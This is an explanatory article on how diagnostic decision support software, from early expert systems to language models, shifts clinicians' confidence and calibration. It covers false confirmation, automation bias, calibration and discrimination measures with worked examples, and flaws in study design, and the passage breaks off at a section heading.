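# How diagnostic decision support changes clinicians' confidence and calibration

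## What diagnostic decision support is and why confidence matters

Diagnostic decision support is software that takes a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results from a clinician and suggests one or more diagnoses that might explain them. Such programs range from the rule-based systems of the 1970s and 1980s to today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The clinician still makes the diagnosis, but a suggestion may change it. The suggestion may also change how sure the clinician feels, which can do harm even when the diagnosis stays the same.

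Suppose a doctor sees a young man with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large bowel, who has had diarrhoea and cramps for a week. She thinks there is about a 70% chance that the colitis has flared up. She enters his findings into a diagnostic tool, which lists a flare-up first, and her estimate rises to 90%. She raises the dose of his anti-inflammatory drugs and does not send a stool sample. He actually has a *Clostridium* infection of the bowel, which needs a different treatment and which the sample would probably have revealed. The patient is invented, but *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* reports an experiment with doctors in specialist training that used this wrong suggestion for a case of *Clostridium* colitis.

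Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in their *Reply to* Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler, adopt those researchers' term "false confirmation error" for a case in which physician and AI agree and both are wrong. The error is hard to catch because, unlike a disagreement, it gives the physician no reason to review the case. *AI and XAI second opinion*, a paper in medical ethics, traces a dispute about second opinions to this error. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI system give the second opinion unless its conclusion differs greatly from the first physician's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether the AI agrees or not. Agreement can reasonably settle the matter if false confirmation is rare, but if it is common, Kempt and Nagel's rule leaves many patients without a second human opinion they need.

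ECRI, a healthcare safety group, ranked "navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma" first on its list of patient safety concerns for 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats*.

### What the tools take in and give back

Much of this software is meant to remind doctors of diseases they might not think of. Doctors usually consider several diseases at once. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* gives the example of a 50-year-old man with sudden, severe chest pain. A physician may think first of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) while also considering a tear in the aorta or a clot in the lungs. This ordered list of possible diseases is called a differential diagnosis. No emergency doctor can recall every disease that fits every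 patient, and *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the plan for a trial in emergency departments, gives this as the reason for having a program generate the list.

The older tools work from medical knowledge that people encoded in advance. MYCIN, the first prominent one according to *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications*, dealt with infectious diseases. INTERNIST-I and Iliad covered internal medicine, and DXplain and Isabel also handled complex cases. These programs use fixed rules or probabilities to compare the patient's findings with a store of diseases. How they make the comparison affects what the clinician sees. For example, the expert system in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* ranks common diseases above rare ones when the findings are vague and fit many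 conditions weakly. A language model works from patterns in its training text rather than a hand-built store of diseases, and a clinician can paste in the case notes as they are.

A program's suggestions depend on how it receives the findings. Clinicians had to type them into the general-purpose systems that *Evaluating Detection and Diagnostic Decision Support Systems for Bioterrorism Response* reviewed, which is laborious and varies from user to user; a few other systems drew them from the electronic record. Clinicians who type in findings also choose which ones to include. The doctor in the example, already thinking of a flare-up, may enter the cramps and the history of colitis but leave out the antibiotics the patient took last month, a well-known trigger for *Clostridium* infection. The program's suggestion then partly reflects her own opinion. A prototype from Ada Health, which *A Novel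 Diagnostic Decision Support System for Medical Professionals* describes, may reduce this problem a little. The physician marks findings as present or absent, and the program keeps a running list of the further findings that would be most informative.

Other tools analyse medical images or signals such as the heart's electrical trace. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), classifies such software as a medical device. Software that works from symptoms and laboratory values can fall outside that category if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

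Systems also differ in their output. The most common is a ranked list of possible diagnoses, often with scores. For a patient with fever, headache, sore throat, clouded consciousness and several other findings, the system in *Design, implementation, and evaluation of the computer-aided clinical decision support system* ranked acute HIV infection first with a score of 1.61, followed by polyneuropathy (damage to many nerves) with 1.51 and viral meningitis with 0.91. Because a score above 1 cannot be a probability, these scores rank the diagnoses but don't show how likely the first one is.

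Some tools do give a probability, and some name a single diagnosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that names just one if the alternatives are highly improbable and the software meets the other conditions. Any of these outputs may come with an explanation, such as a highlighted patch of an image or a language model's paragraph of reasoning. The form of the output limits what the clinician can check. If the screen in the colitis case had listed *Clostridium* infection second, the clinician would at least have had the right answer in front of her.

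### Pull and push

Diagnostic tools can be *pull*, giving a suggestion only when the clinician asks, or *push*, giving one unasked. The same language model that is a pull tool in a browser tab would be a push tool if it were connected to the patient record and posted a diagnosis whenever a doctor opened the chart.

Charles Friedman, an informatics researcher who had tested whether physicians know when they are right, explained the choice between pull and push to Today's Hospitalist in *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right about being right?* (2005). He likened pull to pressing a button in a car to ask for directions. It spares clinicians unneeded advice, and Friedman granted that waiting for the physician to ask "may be the most genteel, professional thing to do". But pull depends on clinicians knowing when they need help, and a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has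 no reason to ask. Push would reach that doctor, but it would also interrupt all the others, and a doctor who is sure may dismiss the suggestion anyway.

### The basic terms

*Confidence* is how likely a clinician says their diagnosis is to be right, given as a probability ("I am 80% sure that this is pneumonia") or on a rating scale. The word can also mean how adequate the clinician thinks the knowledge behind the diagnosis is, which *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* separates from belief in the diagnosis. Two doctors might both put the probability of Alzheimer's disease at 60%, one after a full set of tests and the other after a ten-minute conversation. Calibration research needs to measure belief in the diagnosis, because that can be compared with how often the diagnosis turns out to be right.

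*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of diagnoses that are right at that confidence. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, give the example of a physician who estimates that 10% of her initial diagnoses are wrong, when 10% are. *Overconfidence* is confidence above the share that are right, as when a doctor states 90% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses and gets about 70 right. *Underconfidence* is confidence below that share, as when a doctor states 60% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses and gets about 80 right. Researchers use several formulas to measure the gap.

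Strictly, all three terms describe a series of diagnoses. The doctor who said 90% and missed the *Clostridium* infection may be perfectly calibrated, because we would expect one in ten of her 90% diagnoses to be wrong. But researchers often call a clinician overconfident about a single patient, meaning only that she was sure and was wrong.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates a clinician's right diagnoses from the wrong ones. A doctor who reports 90% confidence in her right diagnoses and 50% in her wrong ones discriminates well. Psychologists, including Fraundorf and colleagues, also call this resolution. A doctor can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. If she reports 70% confidence in every diagnosis and is right 70% of the time, her calibration is perfect, but her confidence can't show which patients she has misdiagnosed.

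Researchers disagree about whether overconfidence or poor discrimination matters more for physicians. Fraundorf and colleagues report that some regard overconfidence as the main danger, and add that it might persist because a misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway, go elsewhere or die, so the physician often never learns of the mistake. Eva and Regehr argue that physicians seldom need to estimate how often they are right overall, but do need to notice when to slow down for a particular patient. Fraundorf and colleagues think both abilities are probably valuable. That seems right for the use of a diagnostic tool, because poor discrimination leads clinicians to consult it for the wrong patients, and overconfidence leads them to consult it too seldom.

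A *vignette* is a written patient case used in an experiment. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) used twelve, including one about a patient with diarrhoea whose correct diagnosis was chronic pancreatitis. Vignettes are useful because the researchers know the right answer and every participant sees the same case. But a wrong answer harms nobody, so participants may take less care than they would in a clinic.

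*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other information contradicts it. The FDA divides the resulting errors into two kinds. Errors of commission involve following incorrect advice, such as when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis of pneumonia because the screen shows heart failure. Errors of omission involve failing to act because no prompt appeared, such as when a doctor overlooks a fracture because the software marked nothing.

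Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that agrees with one's existing beliefs, describes the opening case better than either example does, since the doctor already held the view that the tool displayed. In *Issue Brief #27* for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Biro and Salvador warn that clinicians may look less closely at AI output that matches their suspicion.

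### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

Clinicians can be more or less sure of a diagnosis, whether it is right or wrong. Treating confidence as either high or low is crude, but it shows what clinicians are likely to do next.

| | The diagnosis is right | The diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinician is sure** | Treats, and ignores advice to the contrary, with good reason | Stops looking, orders no further tests, asks nobody, and ignores good advice |
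| **The clinician is unsure** | Orders tests and asks for help that the patient does not need | Orders tests, asks for help, and is open to a better suggestion |

The top right cell worries people most. It is usually called premature closure, which *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* explains as ending diagnostic reasoning too early and failing to consider alternatives. Being unsure of a correct diagnosis often leads only to delay and, as Kuhn and colleagues note, some unnecessary testing. In the interview with Today's Hospitalist, Friedman also warned that the advice an unsure physician seeks may undo a correct assessment.

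A suggestion can move a clinician from one cell to another by changing either the diagnosis or the clinician's confidence in it. At 70%, the doctor in the colitis case was wrong but still unsure enough that she might have sent the stool sample. The tool's agreement raised her confidence and moved her up a row, out of the cell where ordinary caution could have protected the patient.

### Three decisions that depend on confidence

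Psychologists distinguish monitoring (judging how well one knows something) from control (acting on that judgment). For a clinician using a diagnostic tool, control consists of three decisions.

One decision is whether to consult the tool. It arises only with pull systems, which give suggestions when the clinician asks for them. She has to decide before seeing any suggestion, based only on her own confidence.

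Another is whether to accept the tool's diagnosis or override it and keep one's own. The AHRQ brief describes a shift in the clinician's role towards reviewing what an AI system has produced, and expresses doubt that people are consistently good at this. Wies and colleagues set out eight possible outcomes, based on whether the physician was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the physician then changed the diagnosis. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting suggestions that are right and overriding those that are wrong. The eight outcomes also include stranger cases, such as a physician abandoning a right diagnosis although the AI agreed with it. Wies and colleagues designed the scheme for a choice between two answers, melanoma or harmless mole. When hundreds of diseases are possible, the physician and the tool can also disagree and both be wrong, and then neither accepting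 nor overriding helps the patient.

The remaining decision is whether to act on the diagnosis or keep investigating. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* describes certainty about the working diagnosis as one factor that may influence the choice of a test or treatment. How much certainty is enough depends on the stakes. Being 70% certain may justify a short course of antibiotics but would hardly justify chemotherapy. This decision is easy to overlook because it can change while the diagnosis stays the same. The colitis doctor gave the same diagnosis before and after she looked at the screen. An experiment that counted only right and wrong diagnoses would record no effect on her, even though the patient went without a stool test because of the tool.

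### Confidence in a diagnosis and trust in a tool

Confidence is how sure a clinician is of their own diagnosis of one patient, while *trust* is how far they expect the tool's suggestions to be right across many patients. A dermatologist may be 95% sure that a mole is harmless but think poorly of the software that agrees with her, and a trainee may trust the same software but doubt his own reading of the mole. In the melanoma experiment that Wies and colleagues discuss, the researchers therefore measured clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses separately from their trust in the assistance system.

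Clinicians can trust a tool too much or too little. According to the AHRQ brief, those who trust it too much save the most time but catch the fewest of its mistakes. Those who trust it too little may spend so long checking its output that they gain nothing from it. When tool and clinician disagree, the clinician has to weigh trust in the tool against confidence in their own judgment, and the outcome at least shows which was stronger. When they agree, trust in the tool increases the clinician's confidence. The more the colitis doctor trusted the tool, the further its agreement would have raised her confidence above 70%, whether or not the tool had proved accurate on patients like hers.

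## How confidence and calibration are measured

To measure calibration, a researcher needs a diagnosis for each case, a number for the clinician's confidence in it, and a judgment of whether it was right. That judgment can be unreliable. Kuhn and colleagues had two experienced general practitioners mark every answer as right, partly right or wrong, and then settle their disagreements. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, counts a radiologist as right about a chest X-ray if she agrees with the average opinion of five experts, so a radiologist who spots something the experts missed counts as wrong. The confidence number and the formula that compares it with the judgment cause larger problems.

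### Ratings and probabilities

Many studies ask clinicians to rate their confidence on a scale, such as 1 to 5. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that a rating of 4 means little outside the experiment it came from. But when clinicians state a probability of 0.7, a researcher can check whether about 70% of those diagnoses are correct.

Researchers who have only confidence ratings sometimes rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The simplest way is to subtract 1 and divide by 4, which turns the ratings 1 to 5 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Treating the results as probabilities attributes beliefs to clinicians that they never expressed. A doctor who gives her diagnosis the lowest rating is treated as certain that it is wrong, even though she chose it over every other disease. The top rating is treated as complete certainty that the diagnosis is right, and the steps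 between ratings are treated as equal.

The words people use for degrees of belief are not evenly spaced. *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, a study of physicians' diagnostic uncertainty, cites an experiment in which Franziska Bocklisch asked 121 participants to translate such words into numbers. The paper reports averages of 51% for "possible", 68% for "probable", 75% for "quite probable", 84% for "very probable" and 96% for "certain". The step from "possible" to "probable" is more than twice the step from "probable" to "quite probable".

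Suppose a doctor rates her confidence in every diagnosis as 4 out of 5 and is right 72% of the time. If her 4 is rescaled to 75%, she appears slightly overconfident. If she used 4 to mean "probable", and by that meant a 68% chance, she is slightly underconfident. Her ratings alone don't show which is true, and another doctor may mean something different by a 4. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early researcher's remark that "different individuals place very different meanings on the degree of confidence".

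Kuhn and colleagues used a coarser conversion, turning ratings of 1–3 on a nine-point scale into 0, 4–6 into 0.5 and 7–9 into 1. They chose it because the three values matched their marks for wrong, partly right and right answers, and because people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. But under this conversion, a rise from 6 to 7 counts as a jump from 50% to 100%, while a rise from 7 to 9 counts as no change. If a tool made residents much surer of diagnoses they already rated 7, the converted data would show no effect.

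Confidence ratings preserve order, so a doctor who gives one diagnosis a 4 and another a 2 is surer of the first. Researchers can use ratings to study discrimination and to show that a tool raised a doctor's confidence, but not to show whether her confidence was too high.

Stated probabilities avoid the rescaling, but their meaning depends on the task. A radiologist who thinks a collapsed lung is 20% likely is 80% confident that there is none, so Martin uses the larger of the two probabilities as the measure of confidence. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, similarly used a slider that ran from certainty that a claim was false to certainty that it was true. The side showed the answer, and the distance from the middle showed the confidence. Confidence cannot fall below 50% in either task, but in open diagnosis, with hundreds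 of candidate diseases, a doctor can reasonably be only 30% confident in her leading diagnosis.

### Two doctors and four measures

Doctors A and B each diagnose ten cases and get six right. A reports 60% confidence in every case. B reports 80% in the six cases she gets right and 30% in the four she gets wrong. For each case, *c* is the doctor's reported confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong.

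The simplest measure is the average gap:

average gap = mean of *c* − mean of *y*

The mean of *y* is the share of diagnoses that are right, here 0.6. A's mean confidence is 0.6, and so is B's, because (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.6, so the gap between mean confidence and the mean of *y* is zero for both. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The average gap measures only how well doctors know their overall success rate, since overconfidence in some cases cancels underconfidence in others.

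To stop errors from cancelling, researchers sort the cases into bins of similar confidence and compare confidence with results inside each bin:

binned calibration error = Σ (*nₖ* / *n*) × |mean confidence in bin *k* − share right in bin *k*|

Here *n* is the number of cases and *nₖ* the number in bin *k*. All of A's cases fall into one bin, where he says 60% and is right 60% of the time, so his error is 0. B has two bins. She says 80% in one and is always right, and 30% in the other and is never right, so her error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. A gets a perfect score even though he states the same confidence for every patient, because the error measures calibration but not discrimination.

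The result depends on how the cases are binned. If a researcher put all ten of B's cases into one bin, her two errors would cancel and she would also score 0. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that a bin can hide opposite errors in this way. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer cases each. In simulations reported in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the best number of bins grew with the number of cases. Binning is still the most widely used way to approximate calibration error, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026).

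The Brier score works case by case:

Brier score = mean of (*c* − *y*)²

Lower is better. A scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24, and B scores (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.06. So B, who lost on binned error, wins clearly here. Fleming and Lau explain why with a formula that splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + calibration error − resolution

The first part depends only on *p*, the share of diagnoses that are right. The calibration error is like the binned error, but with the differences squared. Resolution, a form of discrimination, measures how much the share of right diagnoses varies between confidence levels. A's score is 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24, and B's is 0.24 + 0.06 − 0.24 = 0.06. B's calibration error adds a little to her score, but telling her right diagnoses from her wrong ones subtracts much more.

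Calibration and resolution can change separately. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared people who saw an AI system's probabilities in different forms. Only those who saw the original, less well calibrated probabilities became better calibrated, and they gained little or no resolution relative to the others. A single Brier score would have combined the two results.

The Brier score also gives doctors a reason to state their confidence honestly. If a diagnosis has a chance *p* of being right, a doctor who states *c* has an expected score of (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *c* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) lists the Brier score among the most popular examples.

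Discrimination on its own has a simple measure, the mean confidence in right diagnoses minus the mean confidence in wrong ones. It is 0 for A and 50 points for B. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with residents in internal medicine, it was about 12 points. A more robust measure uses only the order of the confidence statements:

discrimination = P(*c* is higher for the right diagnosis) + ½ P(*c* is the same for both)

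where P is the probability when one picks a right and a wrong diagnosis at random. Psychologists call this the area under the type 2 ROC curve. A gets 0.5, the result of pure guessing, and B gets 1, the maximum.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Binned calibration error | 0 | 0.24 | A |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.06 | B |
| Discrimination (area) | 0.5 | 1 | B |

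Because the area depends only on the order of a doctor's ratings, a researcher can compute it directly from them, and a general habit of giving high or low ratings does not affect it, as *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes. However, Fleming and Lau warn that the same person will seem to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one. This complicates studies of diagnostic tools, since a good tool makes the task easier. Fleming and Lau recommend comparing a person's discrimination with the best that someone of the same accuracy could achieve, but their method assumes a particular statistical model and suits choices between two answers better than open diagnosis.

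B would make better use of a diagnostic tool. If she consulted it whenever her confidence fell below 50%, she would look up all four of the cases she had wrong and none of the others. Anyone who knew her record could also correct her numbers, reading her 80% as near certainty and her 30% as a warning that she is probably wrong. A could not use his confidence to choose which cases to look up, and relabelling his numbers would not change that.

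The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Martin found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller average gap improved more with AI assistance. When he used a binned error with ten bins instead, the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

Studies also use "calibration" to mean different things. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) uses it for accuracy at high confidence minus accuracy at low confidence, which is discrimination. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports R², the strength of the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Correlation can't detect a constant error. If four doctors are right 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the time and state confidences of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, R² is a perfect 1, although each is overconfident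 by 30 points. In the interns' experiment, R² rose from 0.05 without feedback to 0.19 with the fullest feedback, but the researchers could not tell whether the interns had become better at judging their confidence.

### The mean absolute difference

Some trials use another formula and call the result calibration error:

mean absolute difference = mean of |*c* − *y*|

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe their trial of RaDaR, a language model for rare diseases, in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They used a measure that looks like the Brier score without the squaring, but dropping the square makes it unsuitable for measuring calibration.

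If a doctor is right with probability *p* and always states confidence *c*, she is off by 1 − *c* when she is right and by *c* when she is wrong. Her expected score is therefore *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *p* + *c*(1 − 2*p*). Lai, Gross and Shen derive the same expected value in *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2011) and point out that the score is not proper.

The expression is a straight line in *c*, so the best score always lies at one end. A doctor who is right more than half the time scores best by claiming 100%, and one who is right less than half the time scores best by claiming 0%. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) reaches the same conclusion. Doctor A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.48. If he claimed to be certain of all ten diagnoses, his score would appear to improve to 0.40, but his average gap would go from zero to 40 points of overconfidence.

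Clinicians in a trial aren't trying to optimize this score, but it can still mislead because it changes with their accuracy. A perfectly calibrated doctor of this kind, whose stated confidence *c* equals their accuracy *p*, scores 2*p*(1 − *p*). In the RaDaR trial, accuracy was roughly 28% for physicians who had only internet search and 49% for those who also had RaDaR. At those accuracies, the perfectly calibrated doctor would score 0.40 and 0.50. A tool that raised accuracy by that much and left calibration perfect would therefore seem to make calibration worse by a quarter. Above 50% accuracy, the bias reverses and further improvement lowers the score. The same doctor's Brier score would also rise, from 0.20 to 0.25, as accuracy went from 28% to 49%, so researchers need to split it into components before they draw conclusions about calibration.

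The mean absolute difference can also be larger in the group with the smaller average gap. Kuhn and colleagues reported both measures for residents who either did or did not see the correct diagnosis after each case. With this feedback, the average gap was smaller (0.15 against 0.22), but the mean absolute difference was larger (0.46 against 0.42). Neither difference was statistically significant, so feedback may not have affected either measure. The two measures may have disagreed because residents who got feedback were less confident in their right diagnoses (5.9 against 6.5 on the nine-point scale) but almost as confident in their wrong ones (5.1 against 5.3). Their confidence therefore discriminated somewhat less well between right and wrong diagnoses.

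### Problems of design

Many experiments ask clinicians for a diagnosis and a confidence rating, show them the tool's suggestion, and ask again. This design can't separate the effect of the suggestion on confidence from the effect of thinking about the case a second time. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after seeing advice that the researchers had invented and presented as coming from an AI system. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and confidence rose by 5.7. Rereading a case is unlikely to reduce accuracy that much, so the advice must explain most of the fall. But a second look alone might easily raise confidence by a few points.

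A control group that also reviews each case a second time, but without the tool, helps separate the tool's effect from the effect of a second look. In the RaDaR trial, this group was the physicians who had only internet search. Studies can also have each clinician judge some cases with the tool and others without it. Martin's data come from three experimental designs. One introduced AI only at the second review of each case, and he notes that this design cannot separate access to AI from repeat exposure.

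Confidence in wrong diagnoses is the figure that matters most for safety, but it is easy to misread because it can rise when a tool corrects mainly the errors a doctor was unsure about. Suppose a doctor sees twenty patients without a tool and misdiagnoses ten, eight with 40% confidence and two with 90%. With a tool, she accepts its advice where she is unsure and ignores it where she is sure. This corrects six of the eight low-confidence errors, leaving two errors at 40% and two at 90%. Her average confidence when wrong rises from 50% to 65%, and the share of her errors made with high confidence rises from 20% to 50%. Yet she is no more confident in any wrong diagnosis than she was before, and six more patients are diagnosed correctly.

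Counting confident errors as a share of all cases avoids this illusion, because the doctor made two confident errors in twenty cases both times. Researchers can also choose in advance which cases the tool will get wrong and compare doctors' confidence on those cases with and without it, provided they include both right and wrong answers.

Lakhlifi and colleagues found a related pattern without a tool when they asked clinicians and medical students to judge twelve claims about vaccine efficacy and *p* values. Those who got more claims right were also more confident in the ones they got wrong. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was 32.5 points among people with three correct answers and 14.2 points among those with eight. So if two groups differ in accuracy, they may also differ in their confidence in wrong answers for reasons unrelated to a tool.

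A small number of cases can also make a well-calibrated doctor look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated doctor says 70% every time, chance alone will put her share of right diagnoses an average of about 11 points away from 70% over ten cases. Over five cases, the number each physician had in the RaDaR trial, the average distance is 17 points, and she can't get a gap of zero because five cases allow only multiples of 20%. It takes about a hundred cases to bring the average distance down to 4 points. Even B's binned error of 0.24 may be luck. If her 80% and 30% ratings were perfectly calibrated, she would still have about a 6% chance of getting all six 80% cases right and all four 30% cases wrong.

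These chance errors cancel when researchers average signed gaps over many clinicians, but not when they average unsigned gaps. Seventy perfectly calibrated doctors with five cases each would have an average signed gap close to zero but an average unsigned gap of 17 points. Binned error has the same fault, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that it is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. A trial with a few cases per clinician can therefore estimate whether the group as a whole is overconfident, but it can't identify which clinicians are. Martin was better able to identify them, with an average of almost 1,400 stated probabilities per radiologist, although many concerned different findings on the same X-ray.

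## What a suggestion should do to confidence, and why it can do more

When the tool listed a flare-up first, the doctor in the colitis case went from 70% to 90% sure of a wrong diagnosis. How often clinicians are right when a tool agrees with them is a better test of whether 90% was too high than her mistake, because she could not know the answer when she settled on the number. That rate depends on the clinician's accuracy, the tool's accuracy and how often the two make the same mistake.

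### Agreement between independent judgments

Suppose each patient has one of two diseases. The clinician picks the right one 70% of the time, and the tool does so 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the tool is right for 80% of the patients she diagnoses correctly and for 80% of those she gets wrong. Among 100 patients, both are right for 56 (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong for 6 (0.3 × 0.2). Only the clinician is right for 14, and only the tool for 24.

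The clinician and the tool agree on 62 patients and are right for 56 of them, or 90%. They disagree on 38, and the clinician is right for 14 of those, or 37%. A calibrated clinician's confidence should therefore rise from 70% to 90% when the tool agrees and fall to 37% when it disagrees.

The same calculation works for a single patient if she uses odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

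odds after agreement = odds before × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the tool's accuracy. At 80%, agreement multiplies her odds by 4 and disagreement divides them by 4. Agreement should therefore raise her confidence from 50% to 80%, or from 95% to just under 99%. Because the right increase depends on how sure she was to begin with, the average increase across many patients is weak evidence of whether clinicians respond sensibly.

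If confidence in the original diagnosis rises after agreement, it has to fall after disagreement. In the example, 62 patients at 90% and 38 at 37% average 70%, which is how often her original diagnosis was right. A clinician who moved to 90% after every agreement but stayed at 70% after every disagreement would average 82%, making her overconfident by 12 points even though every rise was justified.

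The colitis doctor and the tool agree on 62 patients, and both are wrong about 6 of them. Her confidence should still rise to 90% for those 6, because she has no way to tell them from the other 56. A rise in confidence after agreeing with wrong advice is therefore an error of reasoning only if it is larger than the agreement warrants. To detect that error, a researcher needs to know what the clinicians had reason to believe about the tool's accuracy, and how far its errors overlap with theirs. The doctor's rise from 70% to 90% is warranted if the tool is right 80% of the time and errs independently of her.

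### When the same cases are hard for both

The clinician's and the tool's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a patient whose symptoms resemble another disease may mislead both. For example, the clinician might be right for 95% of the easier half of patients and 45% of the harder half, while the tool is right for 98% and 62%. The clinician does slightly worse than a coin toss in the harder half because those patients look as if they have the other disease. Overall accuracy is still 70% for the clinician and 80% for the tool.

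| | Both right, per 100 patients | Both wrong, per 100 patients | Right after agreement | Clinician right after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 56 | 6 | 90% | 37% |
| **Shared difficulty, all patients** | 60.5 | 10.5 | 85% | 33% |
| **Shared difficulty, easy half** | 93.1 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 28% |
| **Shared difficulty, hard half** | 27.9 | 20.9 | 57% | 33% |

When the clinician and the suggestion agree, the diagnosis is now correct 85% of the time overall, but only 57% of the time on the hard cases, where nearly all the shared errors occur. A clinician who reported 85% confidence after every agreement would be perfectly calibrated across those patients as a whole, but 28 points too confident on the hard ones.

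Recognising a hard case helps only if she also lowers her estimate of the tool's accuracy. If she starts at 45% confidence and credits the tool with its hard-case accuracy of 62%, she arrives at 57%. If she instead credits it with the 80% that its maker advertises, she arrives at 77%, which is 20 points too high. This mistake is easy to make when she is given only an overall accuracy figure, even a correct one.

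Agreement is even weaker evidence when the clinician's and the tool's errors overlap more. If the tool erred only on patients whom the clinician also misdiagnosed, the two would agree on 90 patients in 100 and be right about 70 of them. Agreement would then justify 78% confidence, barely more than she had without the tool.

### More than two diagnoses

With two diseases, a clinician and a tool that are both wrong must agree. With hundreds, they can be wrong in different ways, and their agreement counts for more. Let *c* be the clinician's accuracy and *q* the chance that they name the same disease when both are wrong:

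share right after agreement = *ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*)*q*)

With accuracies of 70% and 80% and independent errors, *q* = 1 gives the earlier 90% probability that a diagnosis is correct when both agree on it. If wrong answers were spread evenly over ten other diseases, *q* would be 0.1 and that probability would be 99%. Even on the hard cases, it would be 93%.

But some wrong answers are more likely than others. Almost anyone would suspect a flare-up in a patient with known colitis and a week of diarrhoea, so if a doctor and a tool both miss the infection, they will probably both diagnose a flare-up. They would seldom arrive independently at the same obscure wrong diagnosis. For cases like the colitis patient, *q* may be close to 1, and the calculation for two diseases is a fair guide.

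Agreement is also weaker evidence when the tool shows a long list. Suppose the tool lists twenty diagnoses, and the clinician's is among them 90% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Finding it there should multiply her odds of being right by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6), raising her confidence from 70% to 78%.

### How the clinician's own hypothesis reaches the tool

Errors also overlap because clinicians choose which findings to enter into the tool. In the extreme case, if the colitis doctor entered only findings chosen to fit her hypothesis, the tool would always return that hypothesis, so its agreement should leave her confidence at 70%.

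*Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 2003) examined whether clinicians' prior diagnoses affected what a diagnostic program showed them. Seventy internal medicine residents worked through four difficult written cases with Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which suggests diagnoses from the findings a user enters. They had already had two to four hours of training and two months of access to the program. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, used QMR however they liked and then revised the list. They also saved the last screen they viewed, which gave the researchers 272 usable records of what QMR had displayed.

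Residents who had the correct diagnosis on their own list before they used QMR were more likely to get it into the program's top ten. This difference must come from how the residents used the program rather than from gaps in its knowledge, since with optimal use QMR placed the correct diagnosis in its top twenty for every case. Residents may have entered findings that fitted what they already suspected, or those who thought of the right disease may have described cases better. The study does not separate the two explanations, but under either one, QMR tends to miss the diagnosis for the same residents who missed it on their own.

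The residents also held strongly to their initial diagnoses, and the changes they made depended on whether the correct diagnosis was in the top ten. Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) had likewise found in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, a study of 108 physicians, that the quality of what a program displayed influenced their performance. So a resident who started with the wrong diagnosis was less likely to see the right one displayed prominently, and therefore less likely to change their diagnosis.

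Language models accept free text, but they still have this problem. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, readers described MRI scans and a language model suggested diagnoses from their descriptions. Experts rated the neuroradiologists' descriptions as the most correct and complete, and those of neurology and neurosurgery residents as the least. The model's accuracy depends partly on the reader, because a description leaves out any abnormality the reader has overlooked. A resident who assumes that the model is as accurate for her as for a neuroradiologist will become too confident when its suggestion matches her diagnosis.

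### The argument about false confirmation

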